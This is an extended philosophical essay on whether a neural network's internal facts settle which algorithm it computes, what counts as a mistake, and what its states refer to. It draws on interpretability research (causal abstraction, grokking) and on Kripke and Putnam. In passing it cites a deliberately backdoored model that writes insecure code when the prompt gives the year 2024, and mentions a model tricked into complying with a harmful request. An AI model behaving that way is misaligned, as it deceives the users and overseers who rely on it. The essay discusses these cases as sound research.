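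Jonas and Kording removed the chip's transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to different parts of the brain. Some removals stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong, even though each transistor does a small, general job, like helping to add two numbers, and has no special connection with that game. They also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the screen but which contributed only indirectly to the picture. They concluded that the methods found real patterns in the data without revealing how the chip processes information, for example how it divides the work between units that store numbers and units that do arithmetic.

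The study shows the limits of certain methods. It does not show that the internal facts leave the chip's algorithm undetermined, since engineers can explain the chip very well. But engineers also know what the designers intended, including which voltages count as 1 and what each instruction is for. Interpretability researchers have no design document to compare their results with.

### Causal abstraction

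Researchers can learn more by replacing an activation with one that the network produces for a different input than by removing a part. Such replacements are the basis of a more exact test, which checks whether an algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. It is one if some mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables ensures that changing a variable in the algorithm gives the same output as making the corresponding change in the network. Researchers can use this test to check the counterfactual condition on implementation.

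The function XOR outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One algorithm for it computes a variable E, which is 1 if at least one input is 1, and a variable B, which is 1 if both are. It outputs 1 if E is 1 and B is 0. Suppose a researcher thinks a certain group of neurons in a network carries E. She runs the network on the inputs 1 and 0 and records the group's activations. Then she runs it on 0 and 0, but replaces the group's activations with the recorded ones. In the algorithm, the same swap changes E from 0 to 1 and leaves B at 0, so the output should change from 0 to 1. If the network's output also changes from 0 to 1, the algorithm has passed this part of the test.

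Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree. For a variable V and n possible inputs,

IIA(V) = (number of pairs of inputs for which the two outputs match after the swap) / n²

XOR has four possible inputs, so there are 16 pairs to try for each variable. An IIA of 1 means the algorithm predicted every result correctly. The test can distinguish between algorithms whose outputs always match. For example, another way to compute XOR is to check whether only the left input is 1, check whether only the right input is 1, and output 1 if either is true. Taking the value for "only the left" from a run on 1 and 0 and inserting it into a run on 1 and 1 makes this algorithm output 1. The same swap with E leaves the other algorithm's output at 0. The same group of neurons therefore can't match both variables, although different groups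 might.

### Many explanations for one small network

Maxime Méloux and colleagues used XOR, among other functions, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. Their network had two inputs, two layers of three neurons each, and one output. They looked for explanations in the two ways researchers use on larger models, starting either from a circuit or from a candidate algorithm.

To find circuits, they ran every possible selection of neurons and connections as its own network and kept the 85 that computed XOR without error. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to label every neuron with a logic gate, using a threshold on the neuron's activation to separate 0 from 1. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. This is an undercount, because the search left out labels that apply to several neurons at once and did not count swapping 0 and 1 as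 a new interpretation.

Starting from algorithms, the researchers tested only two candidates. They found 159 minimal mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), where "minimal" means roughly that none was a trimmed version of another. Both algorithms had perfect mappings at more than one place in the network.

The paper's appendix lists all 24 interpretations of a single circuit from an example network, which show where some of this ambiguity comes from. For one of the neurons, twelve interpretations put the dividing line at −0.003, which makes the neuron 1 unless both inputs are 1. The other twelve put it at 0.321, which makes the neuron 1 only if both inputs are 0. The neuron's activation must therefore have three levels, with the mixed inputs at the middle level, between the two lines. Training has produced Shagrir's gate with its output reversed. The later neurons don't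 determine where the line should go, because either choice leaves consistent labels for them too.

Other differences in the list are smaller. Two interpretations agree about every neuron except the last, and they disagree about that one only when both neurons feeding it are at 0. None of XOR's four inputs produces this case. A researcher could force both neurons to 0 and see what happens, which might well show which label is better. Part of the huge total therefore comes from testing the labels only on ordinary runs of the network.

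The circuits may not all support incompatible explanations either. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But if a circuit still computes XOR after the rest of the network is removed, that shows only that it can compute XOR alone. The intact network may use several such circuits together, and an explanation that mentions only one of them would then be incomplete rather than wrong.

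The internal facts also ruled out a good deal, though they did not leave a single answer. In the example network from the appendix, Méloux and colleagues tested all 56 formulas for XOR that fitted the network's depth, and only four had a valid mapping.

The ambiguity grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation, and the circuit figures are lower bounds because the team could not check the densest circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

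Training networks on more tasks had the opposite effect. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly with each added task up to four, but further changes were not statistically significant. Adding noise to the training data did not significantly change the results of the search that started from algorithms, but in the other search it reduced the number of circuits and increased the number of interpretations.

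These are toy networks. A language model is vastly larger but also does vastly more, so it isn't obvious which trend would be stronger there. Méloux and colleagues tried a larger case. They trained a network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, then cut off its last few layers, which were small enough to search, and found 3,209 valid circuits in them. If the rest of the network contains even one valid circuit, the whole must contain at least 3,209, since any of the circuits in the last layers can complete it. The result concerns only circuits, and the task is still easy. The team accepts that language models might not have the problem, but argues that anyone who thinks so should show why it would disappear.

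### Mapping any network to any algorithm

The mappings in these experiments were simple. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if a mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. What they call an alignment map rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers, without losing information, and assigns separate parts of the list to the algorithm's variables. To intervene on a variable, a researcher applies the map, replaces that variable's part of the list, and turns the list back into activations.

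Sutter and colleagues prove that a perfect alignment map exists between any algorithm and any neural network that meet five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Different inputs always lead to different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activations would produce each possible output.
4. The order of the algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of the network's layers.
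5. The network solves the task, so it gives the same outputs as the algorithm.

Because of the fifth condition, "any algorithm" means any algorithm that gives the right answers, whatever its steps are. The theorem covers only swaps that insert values from other inputs, the kind researchers use in practice.

The theorem holds because the activations identify the input when no two inputs share the same activations, so a complicated enough map can compute from them the value any variable would have. Once someone changes that value, the map has to turn the list of values back into activations that produce the output the algorithm requires. The third condition guarantees that such activations exist.

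The result is close to Putnam's. His argument required very little of the rock except that its states were all different, and the structure of the computation came from the mapping. This theorem requires hardly more of the network. Its activations differ from input to input and can lead to every output, but the steps of the algorithm come from the map. The standard reply to Putnam does not help here, because IIA already tests what would happen under interventions.

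A proof that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps on real networks. In one task, a small network had to judge whether two pairs of vectors were of the same kind, either both made of equal vectors or both made of unequal ones. With linear maps, which can rotate the activations but not bend them, two candidate algorithms fitted the early layers well and the third layer much worse. With non-linear maps, the difference between layers disappeared, and the IIA was close to perfect in all of them. Even in untrained networks with random weights, the most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80%. One algorithm stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, which the team thinks is probably because the maps were still not powerful enough.

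They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, with 31 million to 410 million weights. In the task, a sentence introduces two people, Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave a mango to", which the model has to complete with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet non-linear maps could align the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect for models with random weights. The largest model began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most powerful map achieved a near-perfect IIA at every stage of training. These results go beyond the theorem, because a random network does not meet its fifth condition. If a map can make a network that has learned nothing behave like a correct algorithm, a perfect score is no evidence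 that the network runs that algorithm.

### Which mappings should count

An obvious response is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, these maps came close to perfect alignment only when training was complete, and their scores tracked the model's own progress on the task. The way networks work also supports this restriction. A typical neuron first takes a weighted sum of the activations it receives, so it can use information in linear form directly. Linearity is therefore some indication of what information the rest of the network can use.

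Still, allowing only linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly, and linear maps would miss these. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. The dilemma in the paper's title is that researchers who drop the restriction have no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be, while those who keep it rely on an assumption they would have liked to test. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear representation in the Pythia case, but admit they cannot justify this intuition formally.

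Requiring simple maps would not remove the ambiguity in the XOR networks, since a dividing line on a single neuron is about as simple as a map can be. Choosing the smallest circuit does not help much either. Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor sparsity could single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

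A more promising requirement is that the map work in new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with certain names and tested it on sentences with other names, its IIA was low. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names, whereas a map that reflected the model's own method should also work for new ones. But the maps did generalise to new examples of the kind they were trained on. Generalisation is therefore a matter of degree, and someone has to decide which new cases a map ought to cover.

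Researchers can also make the causal test stricter. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for every state of the network and give causal reasons for whatever it leaves out. This would rule out many of their 85 circuits, which work alone but leave out what the remaining neurons contribute. The layer-by-layer match that Ayonrinde and Jaburi require is similarly strict. At its strictest, however, this requirement leads back to the complete list of operations, and they accept that the best level of detail depends on how the person asking wants to use the explanation.

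Another suggestion is to combine tests. Méloux and colleagues point to a 2024 framework that draws on cognitive neuroscience, in which an explanation becomes credible by passing many different tests at several levels of description. Each added test can rule out candidates, so researchers should have better grounds for accepting those that remain. But several explanations could still pass every test, or none could if each test requires something different.

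### Answers from 2026

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend not requiring a unique explanation. They argue that researchers should state which quantity they want to know, which interventions would reveal it, and which hypotheses their evidence cannot tell apart. Those indistinguishable hypotheses form an equivalence class, and evidence can establish the right class without establishing which member is correct.

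They illustrate this with a language model that refuses harmful requests. A probe can detect refusal from activations the model never uses to decide whether to refuse. If changing the activations makes the model refuse more often, the researcher has found a way to control refusal, though perhaps not the only mechanism for it. It is harder still to say whether a different activation would have made the model refuse on a particular occasion when someone tricked it into complying. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. They call this a pilot study and attribute the mismatch to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

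Much of this advice is for researchers who can carry out only some of the relevant experiments. Joshi and colleagues compare them to someone with two iron filings, one of them magnetised, who can look at them and weigh them but has no magnet to tell them apart. Someone with all the internal facts about a network could carry out every relevant experiment. They could rerun the occasion on which the model complied, using the same text and random numbers, and change any activation. The equivalence class would then be as small as internal facts can make it.

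More than one interpretation might still fit. Joshi and colleagues describe an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. Suppose one number seems to stand for speech and another for music. If someone mixes the two numbers in a reversible way and changes the second half of the network to unmix them, the reconstruction is just as good, but neither number now stands for speech alone. Preferring sparse solutions narrows the choice but doesn't guarantee a unique one. To narrow it further, researchers can use data in which the concepts vary separately. If sentiment and topic always change together in the examples, a method may find some combination of the two but cannot separate them. Narrowing the interpretations therefore depends partly on the choice of examples and on people's ideas of what the concepts are, both of which come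 from outside the network.

Barbiero and colleagues, also in 2026, define interpretability by the transformations under which an explanation keeps its meaning. If researchers can transform one internal description into another without changing the model's behaviour, any resulting difference between explanations comes from the interpreter's choice of description. Many of the rival interpretations in the XOR networks would then differ only in that choice. Joshi and colleagues object that researchers who favour the transformations people find natural may overlook structure that does not fit those transformations but still affects what the model does.

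On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control a system. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues warned that some interventions may activate normally dormant pathways in a network, and so give a false picture of how it works. Wu and colleagues replied partly on pragmatic grounds, arguing that explanations found this way still let people predict and manipulate the model. In 2025 Neel Nanda and colleagues argued that interpretability researchers should measure their progress by behaviour on well-chosen practical tasks.

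Joshi and colleagues answer that success on such a task is reassuring only if it will continue elsewhere. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that fail when someone rephrases the question, and probes that stop working on new kinds of data. With an explanation that picked out the right structure, researchers could predict when such failures would occur. This reply is strong for people who have to rely on samples, but weaker against someone who knows every weight and can run the network without deciding which algorithm it uses.

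Even if two algorithms agree about every input and every intervention, which of them the network runs would matter if they disagreed about what the network was supposed to do. Someone who says that Shagrir's gate computes AND will call a middle voltage from two high inputs a fault, because the output is 0 when it should be 1. If the gate computes OR, a middle voltage counts as 1, so there is no fault. Without such a disagreement, the choice may seem pointless. Physicists use the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which make the same predictions, without having to decide between them.

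## Whether the internals fix what counts as a mistake

The dispute about faults in Shagrir's gate has a counterpart in ordinary arithmetic. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke drew on Wittgenstein's remarks about following rules to argue that nothing in a person's mind or behaviour determines which function she means by "plus". If he is right, her mind and behaviour don't determine which of her answers are mistakes either.

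### Plus and quus

Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Some limit like this exists for everyone, since a life has room for only so many sums. A friend asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, which Kripke names quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

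All her past answers fit quus as well as they fit plus. If she meant quus and wants to keep using the word as before, she should have answered 5.

Kripke himself thinks the suggestion is crazy, but he wants to know which fact makes it false. The sceptic doesn't question the woman's memory and lets her consult every fact about her mind and behaviour. If she still can't find one that makes it true that she meant plus, the sceptic concludes that there is none. This is a case of the argument from rival interpretations, and the sceptic grants her at least as much knowledge of herself as an investigator has of a network.

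The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out two requirements Kripke places on any fact that is supposed to make a speaker mean addition by "plus". The fact must single out addition for every pair of numbers, including pairs nobody has tried. It must also show why the speaker is justified in answering 125 when asked for 68 + 57, rather than just blurting it out. Nearly all philosophers accept the first requirement, but they disagree about the second, and some deny that meaning something by a word obliges anyone to do anything.

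The woman might reply that she learned a general instruction for adding two numbers, which is to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. The sceptic answers that by "count" she may have meant "quount", which agrees with counting unless one of the heaps has 57 marbles or more. The method she learned at school won't help either. The lecture slides *Kripkenstein* point out that any such method uses further symbols that raise the same problem, and that many people who mean addition by "+" could not state a method at all.

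### Dispositions and machines

A more promising candidate is a disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way, as a glass tends to break when something hits it. The woman had never come across 68 + 57, but if anyone had asked her, she would have answered 125. Perhaps meaning addition by "+" consists in having tendencies like this.

Kripke objects that her dispositions are finite. Most numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so a version of quus that differs from plus only for those numbers also fits her dispositions. People also have dispositions to make mistakes. A man who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. If his dispositions fixed what he meant by "plus", his answer would be correct. Finally, what she meant by "plus" bears on what she should answer, and her dispositions only describe what she will answer.

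Suppose she builds a machine and declares that by "plus" she means whatever function it computes. The machine is finite too, because it has room for only so many digits. Its gears can also slip, changing its answer. Calling this a breakdown assumes a standard that the machine has failed to meet, and Kripke thinks that standard comes from the designer. If another designer had intended the gears to slip, the same machine would be working correctly. If the woman points to the machine's program instead of its metal parts, the sceptic can ask what the program's instructions mean, just as he asked about counting.

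### A network that answers 5

Engineers train a small network to add numbers below 57 until it gets every sum right. Then they ask it for 68 + 57, and it prints 5. They have all the weights, so they can find out why. One unit responds to the larger of the two numbers. During training it was never active enough to affect the output, but a number of 57 or more pushes it past a threshold, and its outgoing weights then suppress every answer except 5. When the engineers cut those weights, the network prints 125.

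The engineers believe they have found a bug and fixed it. Someone who wanted a machine for quus would object that U was the part that checked for large numbers, and that the engineers have broken the machine. Both would agree about when U becomes active, what it does, and what the network does without it. Mathematics settles that 5 is not the sum of 68 and 57, but it doesn't settle whether the network was adding.

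If anything, the internal facts favour quus. An algorithm that first checks whether either number is 57 or more would pass every interchange test on this network, with U as the checking variable, whereas an algorithm for plain addition would not. Quus therefore describes what the network computes more accurately than addition does. But calling the 5 a mistake requires a standard that the network can fall short of, and an accurate description of everything it does cannot be that standard.

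### The network that adds modulo 113

That network is invented, and its internals favour the sceptic. A real network gives much stronger support to the view that internal facts fix what counts as a mistake. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, that had learned to add modulo 113. In this arithmetic, numbers wrap round as on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 is 7. There are only 12,769 possible questions, and the network answers all of them, so Kripke's objection about finite dispositions does not apply.

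Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of these questions. It soon answered all the training questions correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the rest rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of late jump "grokking".

By studying the weights, the team worked out the procedure. The network turns each number a into a point on a circle with the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, which the network does by multiplying coordinates:

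cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For every possible answer c, the network uses these values to compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct answer. It does this for five values of k at once (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the results. The five waves reinforce one another at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

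The evidence for this account is unusually good. A weighted sum of those five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores, and replacing the real scores with this sum made the answers slightly better. The network did no better than chance when the team removed the five frequencies, and it improved slightly when they removed all the others instead. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) later reported replicating the result.

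The team also used these removals to follow the network through training. The network first memorised the training questions, then formed the circle procedure while the memorised answers were still in place. Finally, a pressure towards small weights cleared away the memorised answers, and accuracy on new questions jumped only then. Someone who saw only the right and wrong answers would have missed the procedure's growth over thousands of training steps.

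Internal facts can therefore separate a general procedure from a memorised table, even when both give the same answers to the training questions. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) explains why this difference matters, using the philosopher Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge. A system merely conforms to a rule if its answers match the rule, and the same answers may match several rules. It has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule describes a structure inside it that causes those answers. By that test, there is a strong case that the finished network knows how to add modulo 113. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise treats the circle procedure as a principle that the network learned.

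Perhaps the procedure also supplies a standard of correctness. Suppose that halfway through training the network answers 9 to 60 + 70, when the correct answer is 17. An investigator finds that the circle procedure favoured 17, but the remains of the memorised table changed the output to 9. It is natural to say, without first asking a designer, that the network made a mistake by the standard of its own procedure.

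But the weights show only that one part pushed towards 17 and another towards 9. The investigator can call the first part the network's method and the second interference only by assuming that the more general part determines what is correct. That assumption is sometimes wrong. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained their model to write secure code except when the prompt gave the year as 2024, so secure code would have been the mistake in that case.

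A procedure can also run perfectly and still give wrong answers. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some used a different method, which they named "Pizza". It takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and works out the answer from the midpoint's direction. If the numbers lie almost opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. The output scores for such pairs are multiplied by a factor close to zero, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. One of these networks got only 32.8% of its answers right when cut down to a single circle, and 91.4% with three circles. The cut-down network's wrong answers were mistakes even if it carried out the Pizza method perfectly, because the standard was addition modulo 59 and the method was only a means of meeting it.

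Researchers still disagree about how different these methods are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. Nguyen's summary of the field in *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes this framework as unifying all the known addition algorithms. A more abstract description may well be better, but it would not change which answers are wrong.

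### Ideal conditions

A defender of dispositions can say the right answer is the one a system would give if nothing interfered. In 2020 the philosopher Jared Warren suggested that a person means addition if she reliably answers with the sum in normal situations, when she isn't drunk, exhausted or drugged. This explains why a tired adder's wrong answers are mistakes, but the network with U prints 5 on cool chips with no corrupted memory. Nothing is interfering with it unless U is, and people count U as interference only because they already think the network should be adding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related problem for Warren's account. A person could mean some quus-like function but reliably give sums in normal situations by mistake. Excluding her seems to require defining "normal" in terms of what she means, which the account was supposed to explain.

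Simon Blackburn answered the objection about finite dispositions by comparing people to glass. A glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there, so perhaps a person is disposed to give sums for numbers she could never finish reading. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass could be the same physical thing on Alpha Centauri, while a person who could add those numbers might need a brain the size of the universe, and such a being would show very little about her. Similarly, a network with input units for numbers up to 99 has no answer to 400 + 300 until someone adds more units and chooses their weights.

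Henry Jackman's defence is better. He thinks Kripke is wrong to test dispositions one at a time, because what a person means depends on all her dispositions together. A language model might print 5 for 68 + 57 but also answer 125 − 57 with 68, correctly add up a bill for 68 and 57 dollars, and reject the 5 when asked to check it. On the definition used here, these are all internal facts, and they are strong evidence that the 5 was a slip. The sceptic can reinterpret "minus", "bill" and "check" too, but each word he reinterprets makes his interpretation stranger. The defence still has to explain why strangeness counts against an interpretation.

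### Simplicity and naturalness

David Lewis argued in 1983 that addition is easier to mean than quaddition because it is the more natural function. Cases of adding are alike in a way that cases of quadding are not, because quadding involves doing one thing with small numbers and another with large ones. In his words, "quadding is worse by a disjunction." Boghossian doubts that a notion of naturalness designed for physical properties such as electric charge also applies to mathematical functions. Others object that people know what they mean without comparing how natural different functions are. That objection has less force for networks, since nobody expects them to have this kind of self-knowledge.

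For some functions, mathematicians can say exactly what it is to go on in the same way. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (Lewis, Ghani and colleagues, 2025) considers functions that turn one list into another. It requires that removing an item before applying the function give the same result as removing it afterwards, and that the function treat all items alike, regardless of value. Suppose such a function turns [2, 3] into [3, 2]. Because it treats all items alike, it must reverse every list of two different items. Its output for [2, 4, 3] must therefore leave [3, 2] when the 4 is removed, [3, 4] when the 2 is removed, and [4, 2] when the 3 is removed. Only [3, 4, 2] meets all three conditions, so the function must reverse the longer list too. A quus-like function that left the longer list unchanged would violate the first requirement.

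Lewis and colleagues concede that a sceptic could renew the challenge by questioning the symmetries. They also describe legitimate functions that lack the symmetry, such as one that repeats the first item once, the second twice and the third three times. A program meant to compute this function makes no mistake when it does so.

Engineers even build quus-like functions on purpose. Many processors offer two ways of adding numbers between 0 and 255. One wraps round past 255, so 200 + 100 gives 44, while the other stops at 255. Programmers use the second for images, because a pixel that gets too bright should stay bright. For that operation 255 is correct, although plain addition is simpler. David Lewis could accept this, because he uses naturalness only to choose among interpretations that already fit the rest of the evidence. That evidence can include the processor's manual, which is not part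 of the processor's internal workings.

### What the designer wanted and what training selected

Most people would call the 5 a mistake because the engineers wanted a network that adds. They are right, but their reason is a fact outside the network. Someone who wanted quus could download the same weights and find nothing wrong with them. Kripke's sceptic asks the same question about people, so we cannot refute him by assuming that the engineers mean plus. That assumption may still be enough for judging a machine.

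The training objective does not settle what counts as a mistake, although it is written into a program and so looks more definite than anybody's wishes. It scored only sums of numbers below 57, for which plus and quus give the same answers. Similarly, the network that Nanda and colleagues studied could answer every training question correctly from a memorised table. The program that produced the correct answers for training does not settle it either. It contained the instruction "a + b", which would have given 125, but it also contained the instruction to pick numbers below 57, and nothing in the program shows which instruction expresses the aim and which just kept the task small. The objective and the engineers' wishes can even conflict. If a typing error put 28 in the training data as the answer to 19 + 19, a network that learned to answer 28 would have met the objective but not done what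 the engineers wanted.

Biology offers a standard that needs no designer. A heart's function is to pump blood because our ancestors' hearts helped them survive by pumping blood, so a heart that stops is malfunctioning. Ruth Millikan and others built theories of meaning on functions of this kind, and one can apply the idea to networks. Training kept certain weights because they reduced errors, so their function is to do whatever reduced those errors.

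In the example, they reduced errors by giving the right answers for numbers below 57, where the sum and the "quum" are the same. U played no part in this. The 5 it produces is then a by-product, like the sound of a heartbeat, and the theory seems not to settle whether it is a mistake. A defender can answer that training selected a mechanism for adding, and that this mechanism would give 125 without U. I find this answer fairly convincing, and it gives a reason to treat U as interference that the weights alone did not provide.

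But the reason lies in the network's history. Suppose another engineer wanted a network that computes quus and set the same weights by hand, with U as the part that checks for large numbers. The two networks would be identical inside, yet an output of 5 would be a mistake in one and correct in the other. This is the duplication argument, and it works for any standard based on training or design.

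### Shared practice

Wittgenstein looked for the standard for what counts as a mistake in what people do together. In section 198 of the *Investigations*, he argues that a person can follow a signpost only because people have a regular custom of using signposts. He adds in section 199 that there could not have been just one occasion in history when just one person followed a rule. In section 200 he imagines two people from a tribe that has no games, who sit down at a chessboard and go through the moves of a match. We would say they were playing chess. But if they yelled and stamped their feet instead, following some rule that translated the chess moves into those actions, he asks what right we would have to call it a game.

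In section 201 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein presents the paradox that Kripke made famous, that "no course of action could be determined by a rule", because any action agrees with the rule under some interpretation of it. Wittgenstein calls this a misunderstanding. He argues that there must be a way of grasping a rule without interpreting it, which people show when they follow or break the rule in actual cases. He concludes in section 202 that thinking one is following a rule is not the same as following it, so nobody can follow a rule "privately".

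In section 241, Wittgenstein says that people agree in the language they use, and he denies that this agreement decides what is true. He describes it as agreement in a form of life, which is different from agreement in opinions. In section 242, he compares it to measuring. People don't decide a table's length by majority, but if their results varied wildly from one attempt to the next, nothing they did with rulers would count as measuring.

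In his sceptical solution, Kripke concedes that no fact makes it true that the woman meant plus, and instead explains when people are entitled to say she did. They may say so if her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially for easy sums, and if her wrong answers look like ordinary slips. Such judgments are useful because a customer who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts the same way. By these standards, people who use the network to add are entitled to call its 5 a mistake.

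But a community is also finite, and it will never add numbers too long for any of its members to read. If its dispositions decided what "plus" means, "plus" could equally mean a version of quus that differs from addition only for those numbers. Kripke saw this and denied that he was offering a dispositional theory of the community.

Whole communities also make mistakes. William Shanks published 707 decimal places of pi in 1873, and people accepted them for some seventy years until D. F. Ferguson found that they were wrong from the 528th place on. Those digits were wrong even while everyone agreed on them. A defender of shared practice can reply that the practice includes checking and recalculating, so it could correct itself. That is a good reply, but it appeals to what the community would accept after enough checking, which brings back the difficulties about ideal conditions.

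Boghossian raised a more basic objection. The claim "She means plus" has its own conditions for correct use, so if no fact settles which rule anyone follows, no fact settles whether people are following the rule for making that claim. This seems to me to undermine Kripke's solution as an account of all meaning. It is a much weaker objection to the modest view that people mean plus by "plus", whatever explains it, and that their practice of adding sets the standard for machines they use to add.

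John McDowell rejects the sceptic's demand. He thinks the sceptic wrongly assumes that whatever is in a person's mind needs an interpretation before anything can accord with it. Alexander Miller develops a similar position. He holds that a person's intention to add is a basic fact that nobody can explain in simpler terms, and that training in a shared practice enables her to have it. Boghossian draws a more radical conclusion from the finiteness of dispositions. He argues that if people mean anything definite, what they mean does not supervene on facts that don't involve meaning. If he is right, all the physical facts about a system's internals, surroundings and history could still fail to settle what it means.

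### A challenge for tests of generalisation

Developers usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, to judge whether a model has learned a rule. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, argue that no benchmark score can establish this, because any finite set of correct answers fits many rules, even when the questions differ from the training data. They also point out that a speaker belongs to a practice in which people keep correcting her, whereas a benchmark only records past judgements.

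They therefore test whether a model can keep applying a rule as the problems get bigger. In one experiment, they gave models a written procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked them to write out every step. As the numbers grew from 5 digits to 35, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B fell from 90% to 39%, and that of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82% to zero. Qwen3-32B got 90 of the 100 five-digit sums right, but it carried out the procedure correctly in only 24 of those, so its correct answers were poor evidence that it had followed the rule.

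In separate tests of addition, Barman and colleagues found that models did almost perfectly on numbers of the lengths they had seen in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. They say the plus/quus problem predicts this, but Kripke's sceptical argument applies just as well to a model that never gets a sum wrong. The argument therefore doesn't predict the collapse, which is an ordinary empirical finding about these models. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and Qwen3 from 2025, so newer systems may do better.

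The written steps are also only more output, as the blog post *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* points out about models that write out their reasoning. The post suggests that mechanistic analysis could be better evidence that a model follows a rule, and it clearly was for the network that adds modulo 113. But Barman and colleagues could mark the long sums wrong only because they had already decided that the models should be adding.

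Even that decision is not enough to mark an answer as right or wrong. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied receives symbols, and its answers are correct if each symbol stands for its usual number. If "0" stood for 1, "1" for 2 and so on, with the last symbol standing for 0, the same network with the same weights would get every sum wrong by one.

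## Whether the internals fix what internal states refer to

Which numbers the modular-addition network is adding depends on how people use its symbols. Externalists about content think that what most internal states are about also depends partly on facts outside the system. They argue for this mainly with thought experiments that supply cases for the duplication argument.

### Water, arthritis, coins and a swamp

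The best-known of these thought experiments comes from Hilary Putnam's *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975). Twin Earth is a planet almost exactly like Earth, with a duplicate of everyone who lives here. The one difference is that its rivers and taps contain XYZ, Putnam's abbreviation for a long chemical formula, instead of H2O. XYZ looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750, when nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, a man called Oscar lives on Earth and has a duplicate on Twin Earth. Oscar uses the word "water" for H2O, while his duplicate uses it for XYZ, the only liquid he has ever heard anyone call "water".

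Putnam used the case against two assumptions that he found in most earlier theories of meaning. The first is that knowing what a word means is just being in a certain psychological state, which a person could be in whatever existed outside him. The second is that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the word is true of. If both assumptions held, "water" would have the same extension for both men, because they are in the same psychological state. It doesn't, so the assumptions can't both be true. Putnam kept the second and concluded that meanings are not in the head. Other philosophers extended the argument to thoughts. Oscar believes there is water in the ocean, but his duplicate has a belief about XYZ instead.

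A critic can deny that the extensions differ. When chemists discovered heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, they counted it as a kind of water, and a visitor to Twin Earth might say the same of XYZ. Cohen (2008) replies that heavy water had been in Earth's lakes all along, at about one part in 6,500, whereas XYZ is a different liquid that happens to resemble water. Putnam later made the matter less clear-cut. In *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'* (1982), he wrote that he would translate the Twin Earth word as "water", sometimes with a footnote about XYZ and sometimes without, depending on why he was translating. Critics have also pointed out that Oscar's body is mostly water, so his duplicate can't match him molecule for molecule, but this objection doesn't apply if the duplicates are machines.

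In 1979, Tyler Burge gave an example in which what a man believes depends on how other people use a word. The man has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it. One day he tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis is a disease of the joints. Burge then imagines the man with the same body and personal history in a community that differs only in also using "arthritis" for certain pains in the thigh. In that community, what he tells the doctor is true. His belief is also different, because nobody around him has the concept of arthritis.

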